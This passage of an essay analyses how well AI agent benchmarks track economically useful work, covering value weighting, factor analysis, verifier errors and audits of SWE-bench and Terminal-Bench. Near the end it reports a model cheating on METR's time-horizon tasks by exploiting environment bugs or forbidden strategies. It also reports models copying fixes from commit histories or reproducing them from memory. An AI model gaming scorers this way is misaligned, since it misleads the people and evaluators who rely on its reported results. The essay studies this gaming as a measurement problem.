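Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they never rated the domains by how easy the work is to check. They therefore couldn't test whether easier domains have more benchmarks. Other explanations fit just as well. People who build benchmarks usually know how to program, and GitHub gives them thousands of real problems with solutions. Demand could matter too. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up almost half of agents' tool calls through the company's public API. But developers may use agents for programming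 partly because AI companies have trained and tested them on it, so this doesn't show whether the demand came before the training and testing.

Law provides some evidence that benchmarks take much more work to build when the answers are hard to check. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, includes a legal benchmark with 1,000 tasks. A language model carries out 60,187 separate checks on them, about 60 per task. SWE-bench, by contrast, could reuse tests that programmers had already written.

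A few new benchmarks can also change these shares. Legal work's 0.3% is only about 58 examples, so adding 300 tasks from this one legal benchmark to Wang and colleagues' data would have raised its share to about 1.8%. Management is getting new benchmarks too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests models on business cases and reports a score of 0.91 for supply chain managers, although its questions involve only three of the eight relevant work activities.

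Other new benchmarks start from a list of occupations and use tasks chosen to represent them. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) began with official occupation records, kept those with suitable digital work, and grouped them into 51 fields. *OccuBench* (2026) covers 100 professional scenarios in 65 fields. These are better samples of work than SWE-bench, but they are too new for forecasters to fit a multi-year trend.

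### Four meanings of economic value

Wang and colleagues measure value by the wage bill, the number of workers multiplied by their pay. GDPval looks best on this measure because it ties with GAIA for the most job families covered and covers far more skills. SWE-bench looks poor because computing work accounts for just 5.8% of wages. If agents went from doing half of that work to doing all of it, the wage-weighted share of work they could do would rise by only 2.9 percentage points.

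Wages show what employers pay for work now, including work they may never give to an agent. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) compared about 888,000 instruction files for agents on GitHub with O\*NET's task descriptions. Better-paid occupations matched the files more closely among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require a master's degree or more. GitHub users are not typical workers, but this suggests that high pay is a poor guide to which tasks people will delegate first.

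Value can also mean the price somebody paid for a particular task. SWE-Lancer does well by this measure, with freelance jobs that paid around $700 on average, although it covers only two job families. Real prices avoid the need to guess what a task is worth, but they exist only for work that a client can describe to a stranger and pay for on delivery. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues) narrows the range further by keeping only fixed-price tasks with a single milestone and then filtering them for feasibility. Prices may also fall once agents can do the work cheaply, which would leave a benchmark's dollar values out of date.

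An employer who already has staff may care more about time saved. Suppose a person needs $H$ hours for a task, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ hours. If the person has to start again whenever the agent fails, the expected saving is

$$pH - c$$

An agent that succeeds half the time on an eight-hour task saves two hours on average if its work takes two hours to check. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a 15-minute task saves about 13 minutes on average if checking takes one minute. If the short task comes up 20 times a week and the long one once, automating the short task saves more than twice as much time. Judged by time saved, a benchmark of routine office tasks, such as OfficeBench, may be more useful than one of long projects. The hard tasks that the third criterion requires may not be the ones that save the most time.

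(Workers may have their own view of which time is worth saving. According to the research group ACTION, JobBench selects tasks that professionals want AI to take over. The benchmark has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, as *JobBench* (2026) reports.)

The last meaning is the effect on later progress. An AI system that speeds up AI research could bring forward the automation of many other kinds of work.

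| Meaning of value | Benchmark that looks good | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | GDPval | Counts pay for work that firms may not delegate |
| Price paid for a task | SWE-Lancer | Leaves out work that clients can't specify in advance |
| Time saved | OfficeBench | Needs data on checking time and how often tasks come up |
| Effect on later progress | RE-Bench | Depends on whether AI research speeds up in practice |

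### The case for counting AI research heavily

The official occupational category closest to AI research is "computer and information research scientists". The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 37,200 of them, and they earn about 0.05% of US wages. This is only a rough estimate of AI researchers' share, because many people in the category don't work on AI and some engineers at AI companies are probably in other categories. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 0.5%, so a forecaster who weighted benchmarks by wages would give almost no weight to an AI research benchmark like RE-Bench.

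That would be a mistake if automating AI research speeds up AI progress, as it does in the AI 2027 scenario. Suppose that, at the current pace, agents are ten years away from doing most office work. If agents double the pace of AI progress after two years, the remaining eight years of progress take only four, and the total falls to six years. If the doubling comes a year later, the total is six and a half years, so each year's delay in automating AI research delays the automation of office work by six months. Forecasters would get no warning of the change in pace from a benchmark of office tasks, but they might from a benchmark of AI research.

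This argument assumes that research engineering limits the pace of progress. If engineering takes half the time and waiting for experiments takes the other half, agents that make engineering twice as fast speed up the whole process by only a third, and the total in the example would be eight years instead of six. The argument also assumes that benchmark scores track real research. Epoch AI's warning about RE-Bench implies that a high score could appear well before research speeds up.

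A benchmark's weight should depend on the forecast. To predict when AI progress will accelerate, a forecaster should give RE-Bench far more weight than its 0.05% wage share, and check it against measurements of how quickly researchers work. The wage share is about right for predicting how much of today's paid work agents can do. Pimpale and colleagues' choice of benchmarks makes much more sense for the acceleration forecast, but "economically valuable" is an odd way to describe those benchmarks.

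### Does programming skill carry over?

One argument for programming benchmarks is that they are also informative about other work. Wang and colleagues accept that software can do tasks in many domains, so better programming could speed up other work. For example, an agent that writes good code can use it to analyse a company's accounts. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* calls software engineering an "incubator" for other uses of agents.

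Code doesn't help much when the hard part is finding out what a client wants. In the agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to find information or coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks. Tech Brew (2025) reported in November that the best agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. By the end of that year, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 80%. Whole freelance projects are much bigger than bug fixes, though, so task size could explain much of the difference.

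Krsteski and colleagues compared progress across groups of benchmarks between 2024 and 2026 by averaging the best result any agent had achieved on each task. Programming gained the most, rising by 0.63 to 0.80, while office and professional work reached only 0.57. The comparison favours programming, which weakens it as evidence against carry-over. SWE-bench Verified had results from 192 agents, while no benchmark in the office and professional group had more than 18, and having more agents makes it more likely that one of them solves a given task. The legal benchmark also counts a task as solved only if every check passes. Agents passed 29% of its checks on average but solved just 0.2% of the tasks.

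A better test would be to train one copy of a model on extra programming tasks and another on the same amount of legal work, then compare both with the original model on new legal tasks. If the programming copy gained nearly as much as the legal copy, programming skill would carry over well to legal work. If it gained almost nothing, progress in both areas would have to come from something else, such as developers training their models on both.

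If legal scores reliably trailed programming scores by, say, 18 months, forecasters could predict legal scores by adding 18 months to a programming forecast. To check this, they would need results from many generations of models on both kinds of task, using the same scaffold. Krsteski and colleagues ran five models in one scaffold on six benchmarks, including legal and clinical ones. This is a good start, but five models are far too few to estimate a lag. Without that estimate, a forecast for SWE-bench Verified applies at most to the work of software developers, who earn about 2.3% of US wages.

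## What correlations between benchmarks show

If scores on all benchmarks rose together, programming benchmarks would be a better guide to other work, and a forecaster could use whichever benchmark had the most data to predict the rest. Most benchmarks do rank models in a similar order, and one explanation is that they all measure a single general ability. If that is right, the choice of benchmark matters much less than the four criteria suggest.

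### Factor analysis with three benchmarks

Researchers test this explanation with factor analysis. They look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between benchmarks.

Suppose that many models have taken benchmarks in programming, mathematics and law. Programming and mathematics scores correlate at 0.72, programming and law at 0.63, and mathematics and law at 0.56. One factor can explain all three numbers. Each benchmark $j$ gets a loading $\lambda_j$, its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their loadings:

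$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

Loadings of 0.9 for programming, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for law fit the correlations exactly. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that comes from the factor, so general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in programming scores but only 49% in law scores.

Three benchmarks can't really test whether a single general ability explains the correlations, because three loadings can almost always be chosen to match three correlations. Adding a fourth benchmark makes a test possible. Suppose programming, mathematics and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and accounting scores correlate at 0.54 with programming and 0.48 with mathematics. Accounting's loading must then be 0.6, so its correlation with law should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. If the actual correlation is 0.70, law and accounting share something besides general ability,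 and the data need a second factor. Economic benchmarks would form their own factor if they overlapped with one another in this way.

### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?*, by Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford, looks for such a factor in scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model through the same tests in the same scaffold. Zhu took a snapshot of its leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic: a test of work in a computer terminal, two tests in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and GDPval. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve.

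Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. Even with correlations this high, any single benchmark is only a rough guide to another. If we treat 0.79 as an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's result on one benchmark reduces the typical error in predicting its result on another by only about 39%.

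Zhu compared the data with random data of the same size to decide how many factors they support. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation. The largest dimension accounted for 9.53 of the twelve units. The second accounted for 0.91, below the 1.57 it had to exceed to stand out from random data, so Zhu kept one factor. The same test also gave one factor after Zhu removed the effect of release date. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

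This rule could easily miss a real second factor. The first dimension left only 2.47 units for the other eleven, so the second would have needed 64% of that to pass. Zhu also extracted three factors, although no rule supported it, and the economic benchmarks then grouped together. But a harder terminal benchmark and a test of broad factual knowledge loaded on the same factor, both more strongly than the two customer-service tests did, so it is hard to call it an economic factor.

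### Why several factors can still predict better

In the other test, Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven, using either their average or three factors. The errors below are in standard deviations of the held-out benchmark.

| Predictor | Share of variation explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% | 0.74 |
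| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |

The three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. They therefore contain some information that the average loses, even though the first test found only one factor.

The two results are compatible because the tests require different amounts of evidence. If law and accounting correlated at 0.50 when general ability alone implies 0.42, the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise with 96 configurations, so nobody could establish a second factor. But someone predicting accounting scores would still do slightly better, on average, by giving law extra weight.

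However, the predictive result depends on the method. Zhu got the gain with linear regression. With two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by score thresholds, three factors predicted less accurately than the average. They raised the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18, about five to six times the linear gain. Zhu prefers the linear methods because they had the lowest errors. That is reasonable with so few configurations, but the analysis plan did not include a rule for which method would count.

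The extra information is also not specific to economic work. With the linear method, using three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks even more, by 0.048 on average. The predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three, and those for the terminal benchmark included a harder version of the same benchmark. Zhu did not test how well academic benchmarks alone would predict the economic ones.

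The choice of benchmarks therefore usually matters little for ranking models, provided that the forecaster averages several. Some models are exceptions. Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than one standard deviation higher on GDPval than the three factors predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below the prediction.

### How much of the common factor is release date

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so some of the correlation between benchmarks may come from differences in release date. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor (an $R^2$ of 0.505).

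If two benchmarks each owed half their variation to release date and had nothing else in common, they would correlate at 0.5. The average correlation is 0.79, so release date can't be the whole explanation. If release date does account for half the variation in each benchmark, a rough calculation puts the correlation among models released on the same day at about 0.58. A buyer choosing between this month's models should therefore expect rankings to differ between benchmarks more often than the leaderboard-wide correlation implies.

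Zhu also removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the three-factor analysis. The first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 14.9-point drop was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, but its size is very uncertain, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

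Removing the date trend also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training. Forecasters rely on this shared trend when they extrapolate over time, but it is weak evidence that two skills are connected. Programming and legal scores would both rise if developers worked on each separately, and they would diverge once developers lost interest in one of them.

### Tests built from occupations

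An average of general benchmarks leaves about a quarter of the variation in economic scores unexplained, so tests matched to particular jobs might add information. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of such tests called EconEvals.

The researchers searched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that matched work activities in O\*NET, but found at least 50 good requests for only 143 of its 2,087 detailed activities. To cover the rest, they had a language model play a worker in each occupation and asked it for a prompt that had saved almost all the time a task takes. A stronger model checked whether the prompt was realistic and answerable. If the prompt failed, the researchers asked for one that had saved less time.

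For the comparison with GDPval, the researchers made 50 prompts for each of 43 occupations. A judge model compared each answer with one from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, while the researchers estimate, without much confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000.

Across ten models, the EconEvals ranking for an occupation correlated with the GDPval ranking at 0.67 on average. EconEvals did at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons, though Wan and colleagues report only seven of nine results as statistically significant. This is modest support for choosing tests that resemble the work. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for one occupation has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and adding occupations reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models are used for each. On the other hand, GDPval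 has only 30 tasks per occupation, so even a perfect test would not have a correlation of 1 with it.

Another of their results complicates the general-factor argument. For 20 activities, the researchers had both real and model-written requests, and model rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.67. Rankings on model-written tests of *different* activities correlated more strongly, at 0.86. Noise in the real requests may explain some of the gap, but part of the agreement between benchmarks probably comes from how people write and grade them.

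The judge may also affect the results. On the real requests, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, won 35 of the 37 activities that had a clear winner, ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That would be surprising if the tests closely tracked professional skill. The tests also cover only what a chatbot can do in a text reply, so they leave out the tools and finished documents that much of GDPval involves.

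### Predicting agents' scores without running agents

Pimpale and colleagues required repeated interaction so that their benchmarks would measure more than knowledge. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict agents' scores from 19 benchmarks that involve no interaction. These contain short, self-contained questions, including planning problems, visual puzzles and small programming exercises. The four agent benchmarks they tried to predict were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with screenshots, and SWT-Bench, in which an agent writes tests that expose a bug.

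The study used 14 models and ran them all in the same scaffold on the agent benchmarks. The researchers left out one model and used the other 13 to pick, from almost 60,000 questions, the 100 whose results best tracked the agent scores. They fitted a linear formula to those questions, predicted the missing model's score, and repeated this for each model. The average error was 3.8 percentage points. A related formula picked the better of two models 84.4% of the time. By Song and colleagues' figures, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while running 100 of the short questions costs a few dollars.

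Whether 3.8 points is a small error depends on how far apart the models' scores were. If the scores were spread evenly over 15 points, always guessing the average would do about as well. The ranking results are more convincing, since random guessing would pick the better model only half the time.

The mix of questions chosen for SWE-bench Verified looks odd, with 31 from a planning benchmark and 31 from visual puzzles but only 23 from a programming benchmark. Song and colleagues read the choices as a profile of the skills each agent benchmark requires. But with 13 models and 60,000 candidate questions, about 60 would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 with the agent scores by chance. Song and colleagues tested the predictions on a model left out of the selection, so the predictions deserve more trust than the profile.

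Song and colleagues don't report fitting the formula to older models and using it to predict newer ones. They left out one model at a time, which is an easier test because the other 13 can include later models and close relatives. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used data from Claude Opus 4.6. They warn that errors may grow for models unlike those in the study and recommend refreshing the set periodically. A forecaster would need a backtest like the one Pimpale and colleagues ran, and nobody knows how large the error would be.

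A less drastic way to save money is to run the agent on fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing them. One method groups tasks by features such as software project and length, then takes one from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks this way cut the cost from $225 to $47 and missed the full score by 0.8 points. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because a random 100 tasks would typically miss by about three points for an agent that solves about 73% of the full set. That is close to the error of the short questions, but a random sample of real tasks stays unbiased for any new model, while a formula fitted to older models may not.

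The benchmark being forecast must therefore involve interaction, but predicting its scores doesn't always require interactive tests. The option-space criterion doesn't limit the data used in a forecast. Even if picture puzzles predict SWE-bench Verified scores well, they don't measure software repair. They also can't show when the correlation breaks down, which might happen if developers improved tool use without improving single answers. Chatbot Arena ratings already didn't reflect a difference of this kind between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Forecasters can use cheap tests to fill gaps between agent runs, but they still need the agent runs to check the formula.

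### Scores that rise together at different levels

Correlation measures whether scores move together, not how far apart they are. In the invented job from earlier, success rates on the checkable and uncheckable tasks both rose every year, so their rank correlation over time is 1, but they reached 50% two years apart.

Zhu found a similar effect in real data, using a price index for AI services built from benchmark scores. Dropping the benchmarks flagged for contamination, whose tasks models may have seen in training, left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Extrapolating the trend would therefore give very different answers with and without those benchmarks.

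How closely a benchmark reflects real work is even harder to determine from these studies, because they correlate tests with other tests. Even GDPval's tasks are done outside anyone's actual job. If scores on GDPval and SWE-bench Verified both rise by 20 points, the share of work that firms give to agents could rise by 20 points or by one.

Wan and colleagues tried to estimate part of this distance by having a language model simulate a worker doing a task step by step and note how many minutes a chatbot would save. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, the estimated time saving was 80% to 100% under an older method that rates tasks against a list of AI abilities. In the simulation it was 0% to 25%, mainly because the chatbot had no connection to the restaurant's systems, which a better benchmark score would not provide. Neither estimate involved timing a real host.

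In the simulation, a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks across all occupations. Anthropic's data showed little or no use of its Claude models for 79% of those tasks. Workers may be slow to adopt a useful tool, they may use other companies' chatbots, or the simulation may overestimate the savings. A correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks is compatible with all three explanations.

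## Audits of tasks and automatic scoring

All of these comparisons depend on correct scores, but a verifier can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass a wrong one (a false acceptance). Pimpale and colleagues asked for solutions that are easy to check, but an easy check can still give the wrong answer.

### What verifier errors do to a forecast

Suppose an agent truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and the verifier rejects a share $r$ of correct solutions and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones. The reported score is

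$$y = (1-r)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

If the scorer rejects 10% of correct solutions ($r$) and accepts 5% of wrong ones ($a$), an agent that solves 50% of the tasks gets 45 percentage points from correct solutions and 2.5 from wrong ones, for a score of 47.5%. An agent that solves 95% scores 85.8%. Even a perfect agent scores 90%, so a forecast of when agents will pass 90% is meaningless.

This is hard to see in the early data. In the invented example below, agents' true log-odds of success rise by one each year. A forecaster fits the usual S-shaped curve, with a ceiling of 100%, to the scores from years 0 and 1.

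| Year | True success | Reported score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 67.1% | – |
| 2 | 88% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 98% | 88.5% | 95.9% |

In year 2, the forecast is off by about two points, which most people would attribute to noise. The forecast curve reaches 90% after 2.8 years. Agents actually solve 90% of the tasks after 2.2 years, but their score never reaches 90%.

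False acceptances distort scores most when true success is low. With the same error rates, a true success rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, and 4% is measured as 8.4%, so doubling true success raises the score by only a quarter.

Real scoring errors are tied to particular tasks. Some tasks have tests that reject every solution, so no agent can score 100%. Others have tests that require a detail an agent is unlikely to include, though it can still pass by luck or by remembering the original solution.

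### Two estimates for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These were the tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

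In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not mentioned in the issue, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In about 26, the tests checked for behavior not requested in the issue. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

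Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. If no solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best agent of 2025, which scored 80.9%, would have solved almost 97% of the remaining tasks. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% and the survey median of 88% would both have been above that maximum.

But agents can pass some of these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. To reach the 96% score that a business report gave for October 2026, an agent would have to pass at least 62 of the 82 faulty tasks. Either the auditors were too harsh, or much of the top end of the scale measures how well a model can reproduce the original fix from memory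 or by guessing.

Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. They got the 10% by assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved.

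At a 35% fault rate, about 143 suspect tasks would make 10% of the benchmark faulty, and OpenAI audited almost exactly that many. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how often the reviewers found a fault. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this difference, since the 95% interval for 14 out of 40 is about 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain were not especially lenient either, as they deliberately judged strictly to get an upper bound. My best guess is that OpenAI found more faults because it had six engineers review each task, and they noticed things that a smaller review misses.

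Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down in 2025, partly because of the lower estimate and partly because a large share of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a task that some model has solved can still be faulty. For example, a test that requires a function name the task never mentions makes success less likely but not impossible.

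Both reviews started from tasks that agents fail, so they were bound to find false rejections and likely to miss false acceptances. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on false acceptances. That work found that agents had passed the tests with incorrect fixes on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

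### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic programming tasks, but it withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The estimate of 30% lies between these two figures. OpenAI designed the filter, trained the engineers and settled the disputed cases, so this is not an independent finding.

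Models can still pass some of the tasks judged "broken". In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often blamed tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes through; the agents' figure was 4.1%. On the engineers' figures, about 25% of tasks have other faults, which should mostly cause the tests to reject correct solutions. That would put the highest achievable score near 75%, but the best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of those tasks too. Copying may be part of the reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

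The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks would explain only about 30 of those 57 points, even if agents had passed none of them at the start and all of them at the end. The upward trend is therefore reliable, but broken tasks may have distorted its slope and end point.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Benchmarks outside programming have these problems too. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones, including SWE-bench, Cybench, GAIA and OSWorld. The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can do a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the verifier passes an attempt exactly when the agent has done the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity.

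τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, shows how the two differ. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The verifier checks that the booking is the same afterwards, and it correctly reports that it is. But an agent that does nothing at all also passes, without knowing any airline rules. Such an agent scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

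| Benchmark | Problem | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents are not fully separated from the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary their inputs too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
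| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The 31 points for KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, come from re-examining programs that an AI system had produced. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is what an agent could score by deliberately exploiting the flaw, and it doesn't measure how much any published score was inflated. The OSWorld error is smaller than it looks, because the 13 broken tasks were 28% of the browser section but less than 4% of the whole benchmark.

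Developers can fix many of these problems. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a computer-security benchmark whose verifier checked for signs of one type of attack without confirming that the attack had worked. Correcting this and other faults removed an overestimate of about 33 points in agents' scores.

They highlight no measured error for Cybench. Its answers are exact secret strings, which leaves little room for the kinds of scoring mistake in the table but doesn't prevent faults in a task's setup.

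### Newer audits of OSWorld and Terminal-Bench

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of browser and desktop work. They judged that 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrongly recorded as failures. In most of these cases, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected the result. In the others, the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task that asks for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

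For OSWorld, 10 of 57 failures were scored wrongly. If that share held for an agent with a score of 70%, benchmark errors would account for about five of the 30 points it lost. But the share probably rises as agents improve. With the error rates from the invented example, false rejections make up about 10% of failures when agents truly solve half the tasks and 67% when they solve 95%.

Careful reviewers disagree about what counts as a wrong verdict. Two AI models and two groups of people labelled the same 104 failure verdicts, and the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues reviewed no successes, so they could not estimate false acceptances.

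Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to trick its verifiers before its release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found that 28 of the tasks needed repair. In 16 of them, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had stopped working properly because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

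Outside changes keep breaking tasks, so the highest achievable score on a benchmark can fall even while agents' scores rise. Forecasters can't assume that the error rate they measure today will be the same in two years.

The researchers repaired the tasks, released the result as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points. Their fitted line predicts that an agent scoring 50% on the old version would score about 54% on the new one, and an agent scoring 80% would score about 85%. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them would mistake those five points for improvement in the models.

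Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, so before the repair they would have looked like some of the hardest tasks in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that no task in the new version remains unsolved. The criterion that tasks should be difficult is hard to apply using scores alone, because a forecaster who looks for tasks that agents fail will collect both hard tasks and broken ones.

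Time limits can have a similar effect. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ended because time ran out. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold than in a plainer one, but most of that gap disappeared when the model had up to 32 times as long. OpenAI's scaffold mostly made the model faster, though the original scores could be misread as showing that it made the model more capable.

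AI systems did part of the audit but could not have done it alone. The automated workflow had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the final list of repairs, which works out to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and 8 missed faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues therefore had maintainers review every change.

Their repairs removed some false acceptances, but *Veritas* (2026) looks for them more directly by giving official verifiers deliberately faulty results. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a faulty result. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 57 of 146 tasks had checks that were too weak, and in 24 of these the comparison of database records passed an agent that had done nothing. These counts show how many verifiers can go wrong, but the effect on real scores depends on how often agents produce such results.

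### Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

A large option space makes an agent benchmark informative, but it also makes the verifier harder to protect. An agent that can run any command may be able to find the expected answer or exploit a bug in the test environment, whereas a model taking a multiple-choice test can guess but can't change how its answers are scored.

How much this can matter became clear in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its time-horizon tasks. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. Its estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

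| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Changing the scoring rule for one model moves its result from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. One reason for the large gap is the shortage of long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

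None of the three rules measures ability directly. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on the other 20, 8 of which it could have solved without cheating. Its true ability is 68%. Counting the cheating as failure gives 60%, and counting it as success gives 80%. Leaving those tasks out gives 75%, which is also too high because the agent cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it.

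For a forecast about useful work, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three, since an employer gets nothing from a program that only appears to work. But it can distort a trend, because a model trained to cheat less than its predecessor could score higher without being more capable. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. Undetected cheating also still counts as success under this rule.

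METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it cannot help establish whether the trend has continued, because it uses the trend as evidence.

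## Expert grading and workplace studies

An agent can pass every test without cheating and still produce work that nobody wants to use. Finding out how often this happens requires experts to review the work, which costs far more than running a test suite.

### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic scaffold, without seeing the developers' tests. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts (95% interval 19% to 57%).

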